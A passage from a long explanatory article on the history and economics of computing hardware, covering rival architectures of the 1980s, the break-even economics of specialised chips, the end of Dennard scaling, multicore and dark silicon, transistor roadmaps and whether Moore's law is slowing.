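The Connection Machine split up the work further. Thinking Machines, which Daniel Hillis and others founded in 1983, built it with early funding from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. The largest version had 65,536 tiny processors, each with its own memory and each handling one bit at a time. Together they could add 65,536 pairs of 32-bit numbers in about 32 rounds. But a single controller sent the same instruction to all of them, so if half the data needed different treatment, the two halves of the machine had to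 take turns working.

A later model reached about 10 billion operations a second on large problems. Machines of this type cost millions of dollars, and customers had to rewrite their programs to use them. Only a few very large problems suited the design, and it was poor at sharing its time among several users. In 1991 the company switched to standard microprocessors for its next machine. It filed for bankruptcy in 1994. Hooker (2020) writes in *The Hardware Lottery* that its initial DARPA funding had dried up by then.

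### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to build computers for logical reasoning. The programmer would supply facts and rules, such as "a parent's parent is a grandparent", and the computer would search for conclusions by following many lines of reasoning in parallel.

Over ten years the project spent about ¥54 billion, or more than $400 million. Its engineers built machines with up to 512 processors and wrote an operating system in their own logic language. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered the software free to anyone. A follow-up project adapted the language to run on ordinary Unix computers.

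All four designs were classical computers, so under the extended Church-Turing thesis none could solve in polynomial time a problem that takes exponential time on a standard microprocessor. They offered buyers more speed, but standard microprocessors were narrowing the gap every year.

### Killer micros

Eugene Brooks of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California thought microprocessors would displace even supercomputers. He made his case in October 1989 in *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS*, an online discussion with John McCalpin and other specialists. He wrote that the best microprocessors already beat supercomputers at scalar programs, which handle one number at a time. He expected them to win within a few years at vector programs, which apply the same operation to long rows of numbers. He predicted that future supercomputers would contain hundreds or thousands of standard microprocessors,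 and that their makers would design little more than the connections between them.

McCalpin, who was using supercomputers at Florida State University, disagreed. Some of his vector programs ran more than 100 times faster on an ETA-10G supercomputer than on a standard microprocessor. He accepted that newer workstations with vector hardware had cut the gap to a factor of 20. At that ratio, a scientist who gets less than 1.2 hours (24 ÷ 20) a day on a shared supercomputer would finish sooner on a private workstation.

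His other objection concerned Backus's bottleneck. In each clock cycle, a vector calculation typically reads two 8-byte numbers and writes one, so the memory has to move 24 bytes. Ordinary programs need less, so chipmakers had a financial reason not to provide that much bandwidth. Robert Colwell of Multiflow, a company that made unconventional computers, added that this kind of memory accounted for much of the cost of supercomputers.

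The programmer Eric Raymond replied that "speed goes where the volume market is", because the development money is there too. He pointed out that this had already happened to Lisp machines. Chipmakers could spread the cost of each improvement over so many sales that they pushed silicon further than expected.

Most of the market went as Brooks and Raymond predicted. Later in 1989, Brooks, in *Re: Evans and Sutherland quits the superbusiness*, forecast a terrible year for companies with their own processor designs. *The marketplace for high performance computers* (1999) attributes the success of massively parallel machines in the early 1990s to the price-performance of killer micros. The fastest supercomputer in 1997, ASCI Red, contained more than 7,000 Pentium Pro processors. Lazou (2000) warned that the small clusters people were assembling themselves from standard chips were cheap to buy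 but unreliable, especially when novices built them.

McCalpin's objection held at the top of the market. Japan's Earth Simulator, which used vector processors that NEC had designed for such work, became the world's fastest computer in 2002. It was nearly five times faster than its closest competitor on the standard ranking test, but it depended on government funding.

### When a faster machine is worth buying

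Suppose a company launches a machine that is ten times faster than the standard one at the same price, and never improves it. Standard machines catch up in about six years if they get 50 per cent faster every year (1.5⁶ ≈ 11), but take about thirty years if they get only 8 per cent faster.

The company also loses part of its lead before it sells anything. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. Suppose engineers aim for ten times the speed of the chips on sale when they start. If competing chips get 50 per cent faster each year, the new chip will be only about three times as fast as they are after three years. At 8 per cent a year, it would still be nearly eight times as fast.

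Thompson and Spanuth include price in this comparison. Their buyer can pay for one specialised chip, whose speed stays at Pₛ, or spend the same money on a series of general-purpose chips, replacing each after m years. If the specialised chip costs πₛ and a general-purpose one πᵤ, the series lasts for

T = m × πₛ / πᵤ years.

General-purpose chips start at speed Pᵤ and improve by a fraction λ each year. Adding up the work each option does over T years shows that the buyer should specialise if

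Pₛ / Pᵤ ≥ (e^(rT) − 1) / (rT), where r = ln(1 + λ).

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the period, as a multiple of their starting speed. It rises if the chips improve faster. It also rises if the rival machine costs more, because the same money then pays for general-purpose chips over a longer period.

The price of the specialised chip depends on how many buyers share its design cost. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either chip costs κ = $50 to manufacture. A general-purpose chip carries about another $50 in fixed costs, while N specialised chips share a fixed cost F of $30 million. If both sellers charge the same percentage markup,

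T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κN)).

They set m at four years. If a company makes 167,000 specialised chips, each carries about $180 of the fixed cost and costs $230 in total, compared with $100 for a general-purpose chip. The price of one specialised chip therefore pays for 9.2 years of general-purpose ones. If general-purpose chips get 48 per cent faster each year, their average speed over that period is about ten times their starting speed, so a specialised chip must be about ten times faster than the first general-purpose chip to break even.

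Thompson and Spanuth take their growth rates from US government figures on performance per dollar. The table gives the number of specialised chips needed to break even. The figures for 29 per cent growth follow from the same equations but are not Thompson and Spanuth's own.

| Speed advantage | 48% growth (2000–04) | 29% growth (2004–08) | 8% growth (2008–13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 410,000 | 81,000 |
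| 10 times | 167,000 | 98,000 | 27,000 |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 51,000 | 15,000 |

The 48 per cent column comes closest to the conditions the rivals of the 1980s faced. Thompson and Spanuth cite a textbook estimate that processor performance rose 52 per cent a year from 1985 to 2005. Their dollar costs are from 2018, but their equations also give a ratio of fixed costs to manufacturing cost that applies to any period. At 48 per cent growth, a design with a tenfold advantage breaks even if its fixed costs per unit are 3.6 times its manufacturing cost. With a twofold advantage, the fixed costs can be no more than 0.6 times the manufacturing cost. A company that sold a few thousand Lisp machines had little chance of keeping its fixed costs that low, especially once Lisp ran nearly as well on standard processors.

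Some of the volumes are less certain than they look. With 15,000 chips, each costs $2,050, so the comparison runs for 82 years. The equations also give work done in the last year the same weight as work done in the first, and buyers don't normally choose computers on either basis. A shorter comparison would change the numbers, but faster improvement in general-purpose chips would still weaken the case for the rival.

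Fast progress in one design can therefore protect it from replacement. Thompson and Spanuth compare computers with electric motors. In the late 1910s, Hamilton-Beach sold a "home motor" for $11.50 that could drive various household appliances. If such motors had improved as fast as processors, one model might have become powerful enough for a blender and cheap enough for a hand-held fan. The motors did not improve that fast, and manufacturers now put a different motor in each appliance.

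Dennard's rules for shrinking transistors apply to any design, so a rival that moved to each new factory process as soon as the standard chip did would keep its lead, but the 1980s companies couldn't afford to do this. Steady improvement also gives the standard chip little protection against a rival whose advantage grows with the size of the problem, as a quantum computer's would in factoring.

### Software, customers and public money

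People involved in these projects also gave other reasons for their failure. Weinreb blamed missing software as well as faster chips. Customers could run a growing range of Unix programs on a workstation, but only one outside company, the design-software firm ICAD, ever made a product that ran exclusively on Symbolics machines. *The marketplace for high performance computers* similarly finds that available software became important to a supercomputer's success in the 1980s, particularly with industrial customers.

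Thompson and Spanuth estimate that rewriting a program for a specialised chip costs $11 a line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines and about $500 million for Microsoft Office. Adding this to the fixed cost F makes almost no difference for the small program, but for Office it multiplies the number of chips needed by about 18. If standard chips improve by 48 per cent a year, a specialised chip with a tenfold advantage would then need sales of about three million instead of 167,000. Slowing that improvement to 8 per cent reduces the required sales only sixfold. For customers with a lot of existing software, rewriting it was therefore a bigger obstacle than the pace at which standard chips improved. That pace mattered more to a laboratory that wrote its own programs.

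A specialised chip could also fail because it was hard to program, even after general-purpose chips began improving more slowly. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed the Cell processor, whose first major use was in the PlayStation 3 games console in 2006. Thompson and Spanuth report that the companies discontinued the line after three years, partly because it was hard to program.

The equations already include small markets as a low value of N. Small markets also result partly from the other problems, since customers avoid a machine that has little software and will soon lose its speed advantage.

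Many of Symbolics' customers paid for their machines with DARPA grants, and Weinreb considers the agency's cuts in the late 1980s very important. He also describes a backlash around 1988 against oversold expert systems, which are programs that apply rules written by specialists. The end of public funding helps to explain when these companies failed, but it is a weaker explanation of why they still depended on that funding. The US Army had also paid for von Neumann's machine, but private customers then bought enough stored-program computers to pay for further improvements. Thinking Machines had adopted standard microprocessors three years before its bankruptcy.

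Graylin and colleagues instead blame Symbolics' management. Almost everyone they interviewed had a different idea of the company's goals, and its engineers tried to design everything themselves, from chips to an email system. Doing so must have raised fixed costs in a business that already had too few sales to cover them. But bad management at Symbolics can't explain why the other manufacturers of Lisp machines, including Xerox and Texas Instruments, also left the market.

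### The hardware lottery

Hooker argues that hardware also determines which research ideas succeed. She uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the deep neural network, in which many layers of artificial neurons process data one after another. Researchers had invented backpropagation in some form by 1963, and in 1989 they combined it with networks that detect the same patterns anywhere in an image. Most of the field did not take deep networks seriously until the 2010s. Training a network is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers, and a standard processor had to fetch those numbers through the von Neumann bottleneck.

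The rival machines of the 1980s were little help to neural network researchers, because their designers had mostly built them for Lisp and logic programs. Engineers made chips for neural networks around 1990, but had too few customers to pay for new versions. Researchers finally got suitable hardware by using graphics processors, whose development video game sales had already paid for.

The wrong hardware can account for only part of the delay. Suppose ideal chips in 1985 had run neural networks 10 to 100 times faster than standard processors. At 50 per cent growth a year, standard processors would have caught up in six to eleven years. Researchers with the ideal chips would therefore have had the computing power of the early to mid-1990s, which was far too little for the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012. They also needed cheaper computing in general and much larger collections of images.

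Suitable hardware wasn't enough for an idea to succeed either. Researchers who wrote programs around explicit rules and symbols had languages, machines and public money that suited their approach, but it still fell out of favour. This is consistent with Hooker's argument that a breakthrough needs several conditions at once and can fail if any one is missing. Requiring several conditions also makes her thesis hard to test, and she acknowledges that it is hard to find out whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

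The clearest evidence comes from capsule networks, which their inventors designed to recognise how the parts of an object fit together. According to a 2019 paper by Paul Barham and Michael Isard that Hooker describes, these networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for today's standard networks. Hooker expects such chips to make unusual ideas more expensive to try. A new chip pays for itself only if its intended use lasts more than about three years, so manufacturers prefer to build for methods that companies already use.

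## 2004 to 2026: transistor counts rise while gains in speed, power and cost slow

General-purpose processors had beaten their rivals by improving quickly. In the 2000s their improvement slowed, even though manufacturers kept putting more transistors on each chip. In May 2004 Intel cancelled its plan to replace the Pentium 4 with a chip that would run at a higher clock speed, and turned to chips with two processors. The Pentium 4 already produced about 100 watts of heat on a piece of silicon not much bigger than a fingernail.

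### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard scaling failed because of the leakage that Dennard's group had warned about in 1974. A transistor turns on at a gate voltage called the threshold. At room temperature, each tenfold cut in leakage current requires the gate voltage to be at least 60 millivolts further below the threshold. That minimum comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, so better manufacturing can't lower it in an ordinary transistor.

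Suppose a real transistor needs 100 millivolts for each tenfold cut in current, and its threshold starts at 0.5 volts. Under Dennard's rules, each shrink by a factor of 1.4 lowers the threshold by the same factor. The table follows a chip whose leakage starts at a ten-thousandth of total power, ignoring smaller effects.

| Steps of shrinking | Threshold | Leakage compared with the start | Leakage as a share of the chip's original power |
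|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 V | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.36 V | 27 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 0.26 V | 280 | 3% |
| 3 | 0.18 V | 1,500 | 15% |
| 4 | 0.13 V | 5,000 | 50% |

An engineer could ignore leakage for the first two steps, but by the fourth it would increase power use by 50%. This is why leakage became a serious problem only about three decades after the warning.

Engineers responded by keeping the threshold voltage roughly constant. They then could not lower the supply voltage much further, because a transistor switches slowly unless the supply is well above the threshold. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the early 1990s to a little over 1 volt in the mid-2000s, and have fallen only slightly since.

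The insulation under the gate leaked too. By 2004 it was about 1.2 nanometres thick, or roughly five atoms, and electrons could tunnel through it. Tunnelling is a quantum effect in which a particle crosses a barrier it doesn't have the energy to climb. In 2007 Intel switched to an insulating material that could be thicker and still let the gate control the channel. Tunnelling is now a problem in the channel itself. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) explains that it increases the power that transistors with very short channels use even when they are not switching.

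### One generation at a fixed voltage

A hypothetical chip uses 100 watts at 1 volt and 3 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles a second). An engineer shrinks its transistors by a factor of 1.4 and fits twice as many into the same area. The table compares Dennard's ideal with the choices available if the voltage can't fall, again leaving out leakage.

| Choice | Voltage | Clock | Transistors in use | Power | Switching operations per second |
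|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling | 0.71 V | 4.2 GHz | 100% | 100 W | 2.8 times as many |
| Fixed voltage, faster clock | 1 V | 4.2 GHz | 100% | 200 W | 2.8 times |
| Fixed voltage, same clock | 1 V | 3.0 GHz | 100% | 140 W | 2 times |
| Fixed voltage, slower clock | 1 V | 2.1 GHz | 100% | 100 W | 1.4 times |
| Fixed voltage, same clock, some transistors off | 1 V | 3.0 GHz | 71% | 100 W | 1.4 times |

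If the engineer speeds up the clock as before, the same area of silicon gives off twice as much heat. After three such generations, the chip would use 800 watts. If the power must stay at 100 watts, the chip gains only a factor of 1.4, whether the engineer slows the clock or switches some transistors off.

Manufacturers could still double the transistor count after Dennard scaling ended, so Moore's law in its 1975 form survived. However, customers stopped getting most of the benefits that had come with it.

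### Clock speeds and cores

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at up to 740,000 cycles a second. The fastest Pentium 4 of 2004 ran at 3.8 billion cycles a second (3.8 GHz), about 5,000 times faster, which is a doubling every 2.7 years. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz in short bursts, only 1.6 times the 2004 speed, whereas the earlier rate of growth would have taken it past 600 GHz.

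Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. If a designer slows a core by 20 per cent, its voltage can also be lowered by about 20 per cent. Power is proportional to the frequency times the square of the voltage, so the core then uses about half as much (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Two of these slower cores use about as much power as the original one and can do 1.6 times the work.

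They can do so only if somebody has divided the work between them. Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that the part of a program that can't be divided limits the gain. If a share p of the running time can be split evenly among n cores,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n).

If a job takes 100 minutes on one core, and 95 of those minutes are work that can be divided among cores, then 64 cores cut the 95 minutes to about 1.5. The other 5 minutes don't shrink, so the job takes about 6.5 minutes and runs only about 15 times faster. With unlimited cores it would still take 5 minutes.

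| Cores | 50% can be divided | 95% can be divided | 99% can be divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 times faster | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 2.0 | 15 | 39 |
| 1,024 | 2.0 | 20 | 91 |

Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger jobs. A weather forecaster with 64 cores may divide the map into finer squares instead of finishing the old forecast sooner. If only the divisible part of the job grows, and the indivisible part still takes 5 minutes, 64 cores can do in 100 minutes what would take one core about 6,100 minutes (5 + 95 × 64), a speed-up of about 61. Both calculations are correct, but Gustafson's suits simulations that grow with the machine, while Amdahl's suits tasks of fixed size.

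Large data centres partly avoid the problem by running many unrelated jobs at once. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) compares Nvidia's 88-core Vera server processor with a 96-core AMD processor. In Nvidia's own tests, Vera compiles the Linux kernel 14 to 22 per cent faster despite having fewer cores. Nvidia designed each core to be large and fast, which helps with the part of a job that can't be divided.

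The move to multiple cores changed how computers are organised, though each core still runs a stored program. According to ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, this change forced the designers of SPEC CPU, a standard set of speed tests, to rework much of it for the 2017 edition, but they found no comparable shift between 2017 and 2026.

### Dark silicon

Adding cores does not solve the power problem. If voltage, clock speed and the power limit stay fixed, a chip can use 71 per cent of its transistors at once after one generation, 51 per cent after two and 36 per cent after three. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon".

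In *Dark Silicon and the End of Multicore Scaling* (2011), Hadi Esmaeilzadeh and colleagues combined transistor forecasts, measurements of real processors and a model of how well common programs divide among cores to estimate how much of a chip would have to be switched off. Their estimate was 21 per cent at the 22-nanometre generation and more than half at 8 nanometres. They expected parallel programs to run at most 7.9 times faster on average after five generations, in 2024, compared with 32 times if speed had doubled every generation.

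In their model, both power limits and programs that were hard to split across cores held back speed, so better cooling alone would not have closed the gap. But the estimate assumed chips full of general-purpose cores, and designers have rarely left large areas of a chip unused. They fill the space with memory, which switches less often than arithmetic circuits, or with circuits that do one job, such as decoding video, and stay off the rest of the time. Once power is scarcer than transistors, a circuit that is idle most of the day can be worth including if it saves energy when it runs.

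### Koomey's efficiency curve

Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, has tracked how the end of Dennard scaling affected electricity use. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011) worked out how many calculations computers could do per kilowatt-hour at full load, taking most of their performance figures from Nordhaus's survey. That number doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009.

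Efficiency was rising long before the microchip. It doubled every 1.35 years in the vacuum-tube era, because designers' efforts to make tubes faster and more reliable also reduced their power use. Dennard's rules therefore explain the gains of the microprocessor era but not these earlier ones.

Koomey later looked separately at the years after 2000 and found that this long average hid a slowdown. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, he reports a doubling time of 2.6 years for that period and attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling in about 2000. Data from AMD for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the slower trend.

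The slowdown was easy to miss in the long-term trend. Efficiency doubled about 3.5 times between 2000 and 2009, when at the old rate it would have doubled 5.7 times. The shortfall is a factor of nearly five, but the whole record covers about 40 doublings, so it barely moves a line fitted to all the data. A close fit over sixty years is therefore weak evidence that the trend continued through the last ten.

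Koomey and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at AMD, wrote in Electronic Design in 2016 that efficiency rises 100-fold in a decade if it doubles every year and a half, but only 16-fold if it doubles every two and a half years.

The fixed-voltage table gives a rough check on these figures. If a new generation arrives every two years, full Dennard scaling would double efficiency about every 1.4 years, and shrinking transistors at a fixed voltage would double it about every 4.1 years. The observed doubling time of 2.6 years lies between them. Voltages still fell a little, and Koomey and Naffziger note that chipmakers turned to design changes such as multiple cores to offset some of the loss.

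They also argue that efficiency at full load is the wrong measure for most computers, which run at full load only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. If a laptop works at 30 watts for one hour and idles at 5 watts for 99, it uses 30 watt-hours for the work and 495 for idling. Cutting the idle power to half a watt would reduce the total from 525 to about 80 watt-hours without any improvement in the transistors. By Koomey and Naffziger's measure of typical use, the efficiency of AMD's laptop chips doubled every 1.7 years from 2008 to 2016.

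Savings from reducing idle power also run out. In the example, eliminating it would bring the total down to 30 watt-hours, and after that only better efficiency at full load would help. Koomey and Naffziger expected laptops to approach this point in the 2020s. Companies such as Google and Amazon benefit less from idle savings because they keep their servers much busier.

The slowdown came from the limits of a particular switch, the silicon transistor at room temperature, which engineers ran into well before the physical limits on computing with electrons. The physicist Richard Feynman estimated in 1985 that computers that switch with electrons could in theory become 10¹¹ times more efficient than those of the time. By 2009, according to Koomey and colleagues, they had improved by a factor of about 40,000. That left a factor of 2.5 million, or 21 doublings, which would take 55 years at one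 doubling every 2.6 years.

### Wrapped and stacked transistors

Manufacturers have kept shrinking that switch by changing its shape. In the older flat design, the gate lies on top of the channel and controls the far side poorly, so more current leaks along that side as the channel gets shorter. In the finFET, which Intel put into production in 2011, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate covers three sides of it. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin silicon sheets and the gate surrounds each one.

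TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, adopted the gate-all-around design for its 2-nanometre process. The Bulgarian press account *Половин век чиповете се подчиняваха на Закона на Мур за чиповете*, from Money.bg, reports that volume production started in the last quarter of 2025. Compared with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, the new one is 10 to 15 per cent faster at the same power, or uses 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed. A full step of Dennard scaling would have made the transistors 40 per cent faster and halved the power each one used.

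TSMC also told investors in 2025 that chips made with the process would be more than 15 per cent denser, whereas a new generation used to double density. Despite the process's name, no part of the transistor is 2 nanometres long. Xi, Gaddemane and colleagues (2026), in *Are gate-all-around 2D CFETs the optimal architecture for the A2 node*, study a process named A2 for 2 ångströms, or 0.2 nanometres, about the width of a silicon atom. Its gates would be 10 nanometres long and repeat every 36 nanometres.

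Xi and colleagues at imec, a Belgian research centre that develops chip technology with the major manufacturers, explain why silicon transistors are hard to shrink further. To control a gate much shorter than 10 nanometres, engineers have to make the silicon channel less than 3 nanometres thick, and electrons in such a thin channel tunnel more and move less easily. Packing transistors more closely also leaves less room for each channel, so each carries less current. Xi and colleagues conclude that smaller silicon transistors no longer guarantee much faster or more efficient circuits.

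The next design on imec's roadmap, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), can double density without shrinking the transistors horizontally. Standard logic circuits use two types of transistor, one that conducts when the gate voltage is high and one that conducts when it is low. The two currently sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other, so a pair takes up the area of one.

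Press accounts of imec's 2026 roadmap agree that CFETs will first appear in a "0.7-nanometre" process but differ on later dates. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) gives 2038 for the 0.3-nanometre process. The Turkish report *Yarı iletkenlerde yeni yol haritası* (DonanımHaber) gives 2034 for CFETs, 2040 for the 0.3-nanometre process and 2046 for processes below 0.2 nanometres. It also gives a total density gain of ten to twelve times, with a factor of 3.2 from finer wiring and the rest from stacking and better layout. If that gain is spread over the twenty years to 2046, density will double about every six years.

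After that, chipmakers may need a new material. Some crystals, such as molybdenum disulphide, form sheets less than a nanometre thick that still conduct well. In simulations by Xi and colleagues, a transistor made from a single such sheet works with a gate about 4 nanometres long, compared with about 12 for one made from a silicon sheet 4.5 nanometres thick. But the metal contacts at each end take up as much room as they do on silicon, so at the A2 process the new transistors could not sit closer together than silicon ones. The contacts' electrical resistance is also too high. Imec's roadmap introduces such materials, if at all, only after engineers have improved silicon CFETs as far as they can.

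Trakarnvanich and colleagues are more optimistic about these materials, but they set a test that no published device has passed. To pass, a transistor with a gate shorter than 10 nanometres must equal or beat silicon on at least three of five measures, including current, contact resistance and consistency between devices. Researchers have so far reported single outstanding devices, but a processor needs billions of transistors that behave alike.

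In *CMOS 2.0* (2025), Brunion, Kunhi Purayil and colleagues, including other imec researchers, see no proven successor to the CFET. They propose dividing a chip into stacked layers, each with transistors suited to one job, such as logic, storage or carrying signals over long distances. AMD already sells processors with extra memory stacked on top, which triples the nearby memory available to the cores. But stacking makes heat harder to remove because the inner layers are far from any surface. This weakens Moore's 1965 argument that chips would stay cool because they were flat.

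| Step | First production | What changes | Change above the component |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinFET | 2011 | Gate covers three sides of the channel | None |
| Gate-all-around | 2022, at Samsung | Gate surrounds the channel | None |
| CFET | 2030s, on imec's roadmap | Two transistors share one footprint | None |
| Atom-thin channels | After silicon CFETs, if at all | Channel material | None |
| Stacked specialised layers | Proposed | Each layer has its own kind of transistor | Organisation, if designers rearrange processors and memory |

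Brunion and colleagues call their proposal a "paradigm shift", and it could lead designers to put much more memory inside each processor, which would ease the von Neumann bottleneck. But they keep standard digital logic because abandoning existing design tools and circuits might cost too much. The processors in their example still fetch, decode and execute instructions. Researchers have also used atom-thin channels to build small processors for RISC-V, an ordinary instruction set that runs on silicon too.

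### What each doubling costs

New transistor shapes require more manufacturing steps and more expensive machines. In 2022 Intel announced that it would spend more than $20 billion on two factories in Ohio. A $10 billion factory that processed 30,000 silicon discs a month for five years would produce 1.8 million discs, so each would have to earn about $5,600 to cover the cost of the factory, before materials, electricity and staff.

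Transistors get cheaper only if density rises faster than the cost of a silicon wafer, so a 15 per cent rise in wafer cost would cancel a density gain of 15 per cent. Moore justified his forecast by the falling cost per component, and that fall is no longer assured, even though the number of components is still rising.

Customers may still pay for the newest chips because they save electricity or do more work in the same space. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that performance gains in data-centre graphics processors have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use, unlike the gains in ordinary processors in the late twentieth century.

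Doubling chip density also became harder, taking more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s, according to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The paper estimates how many researchers companies could have paid for by dividing their spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while density kept doubling about every two years, a continuous growth rate of about 35 per cent a year.

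By the paper's measure, research productivity, or progress per researcher, fell by nearly 7 per cent a year, halving every decade. If the industry had stopped adding researchers and productivity had kept falling at that rate, the doubling time would have grown from two years to four after one decade and eight after two. The line on Moore's graph stayed straight because the industry added enough researchers to offset the decline in progress from each one.

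The spending also paid for work on speed, power and new kinds of chip as well as density, so the measured fall in productivity is too steep if the share of such work increased over time. But that work would have to account for most of the 18-fold rise in research to reverse the conclusion. The finding also counts against Kurzweil's assumption that computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, since equal percentage gains in chipmaking needed more and more research.

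### Dead, slowing or on schedule

Experts who disagree about whether Moore's law has ended are often measuring different things. For example, NTV's *Moore yasası* (2026) reports that Domenico Vicinanza, a data scientist at Anglia Ruskin University, thinks the law has ended. He is concerned with the automatic gains in speed that came from shrinking transistors, and asks what will replace them. Clock speeds have barely risen since 2004, so the case is strong on that measure.

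People who say Moore's law continues usually cite the number of transistors per chip. Design & Reuse's *Transistor Count Trends Continue to Track with Moore's Law* (2020) reports that the research firm IC Insights concluded that transistor counts were still doubling every two years, although growth had slowed for some types of chip. TechInsights' *50 Billion Transistors in 50 Years* starts with the Intel 4004's 2,300 transistors and doubles the number every two years, which gives 54 billion in 2020, the same number as in Nvidia's A100 graphics processor of that year.

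The match is partly due to larger chips. The 4004 covered about 12 square millimetres and the A100 covers 826. Of the 24.5 doublings in transistor count between them, about six came from making the chip bigger and about eighteen from packing transistors more closely, so density doubled every 2.7 years rather than every two. The comparison also sets a small general-purpose processor against one of the largest specialised ones ever made.

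Making chips larger can't double transistor counts many more times, because the machines that print chips can expose only about 850 square millimetres at a time. Manufacturers now join several pieces of silicon in one package. Apple's M3 Ultra processor of 2025 joins two such pieces and has 184 billion transistors, according to Trakarnvanich and colleagues. Counting it as one chip keeps the total closer to the old trend. Tuomi foresaw this kind of problem when he asked what counts as a "chip".

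Comparing processors of one broad type avoids part of this difficulty. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) plots the average number of transistors on general-purpose processors from 1975 to 2025 against a line that doubles every two years, and concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". Because his trend line covers all fifty years, it can show that growth has averaged less than Moore's rate, but not when growth slowed. Determining that requires comparing the early years with the late ones, as Koomey did for energy efficiency.

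Other researchers can now do this with the data behind his graph. MIT released its Processor Database on 17 November 2026, and Koomey (2026) announced it the next day in *MIT processor database just released*. The database combines the records that he and Zachary Schmidt collected with those of Neil Thompson's group at MIT, and it also covers graphics processors. An article on the results was still under review at the time.

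The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis of a list on Wikipedia, makes the comparison with weaker data. It gives a doubling time of 2.12 years from 1970 to 2026. When the data are split at the median year, the doubling time rises from 2.08 years in the earlier half to 2.44 years in the later half, but the difference could be due to chance. The later chips also scatter much more widely around the trend, probably because the word "microprocessor" now covers everything from phone chips to huge server processors. This result is consistent with Koomey's conclusion but does not confirm it.

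Density gives clearer evidence of a slowdown. According to DonanımHaber, the density of logic circuits rose about 50 per cent a year from 1998 to 2010, doubling every 1.7 years, and much more slowly afterwards. In late 2023 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said the industry's doubling time was closer to three years, as Money.bg also reports.

The number of transistors in the largest products is still near the old trend, partly because those products have grown. Density is rising more slowly, efficiency is improving more slowly than it did before 2000, and clock speed is hardly rising at all.

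### How far a curve can be extended

A forecaster who has chosen one of these quantities still has to decide how far to trust its past growth. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond give a general answer in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), which treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random amount with a typical size of K. The random changes persist, so a year of unusually fast progress lowers the expected cost in every later year.

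The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes and extends the line τ years ahead. If the random changes are independent of each other, the variance of the forecast error is

K² × (τ + τ² / m).

The first term, τ, comes from future random changes. The second comes from estimating the drift from a limited record, since a small error in the drift grows with every year of the forecast. The two terms are equal when τ = m, which is when the forecast covers as many years as the data. In longer forecasts, uncertainty about the drift contributes more than the random changes do.

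The table shows the typical error (one standard deviation) as a factor by which the result may be too high or too low. The illustrative value K = 0.2 means that yearly changes typically differ from the trend by about 20 per cent.

| Years ahead | 5 years of data | 20 years of data | Error in the date, with 20 years of data and a two-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | 0.6 years |
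| 5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 years |
| 20 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 3.6 years |
| 40 | 44 | 8.9 | 6.3 years |

Farmer and Lafond tested the approach on the cost records of 53 technologies. They repeatedly chose a past date, made a forecast using only the earlier data, and compared it with what happened. Good years tend to follow good years, which makes the errors larger. After they allowed for this, the spread of the errors matched their theory well across very different technologies.

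By this reasoning, a forecast gets less precise the further ahead it looks, with no sharp limit such as the fifteen years Bostrom suggested for Moore's law. The date when a quantity will reach a given level is also harder to predict when progress is slow. With twenty years of data, a twenty-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 3.5. That error equals 3.6 years of progress if the quantity doubles every two years, but 11 years if it doubles every six, as density would on imec's roadmap.

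The formula assumes that the drift stays constant. Suppose someone in 2000 had used the 54 years of data since 1946 to extend Koomey's 1.57-year doubling to 2016. If efficiency then doubled every 2.6 years, the forecast was about 16 times too high. With K at 0.2, the formula gives a typical error of 2.5 times, so a 16-fold error should happen about once in 500 forecasts. In 1974, Dennard's group had published the reason to expect a change, in their remarks on leakage, but the curve up to 2000 showed no sign of it.

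## 2006 to 2026: specialised processors and where their gains came from

Clock speed does not reflect the largest hardware gains made after 2004. Nvidia's fastest chip for running neural networks performed about 4 trillion operations a second in 2012 and 4,000 trillion in 2023, according to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally.

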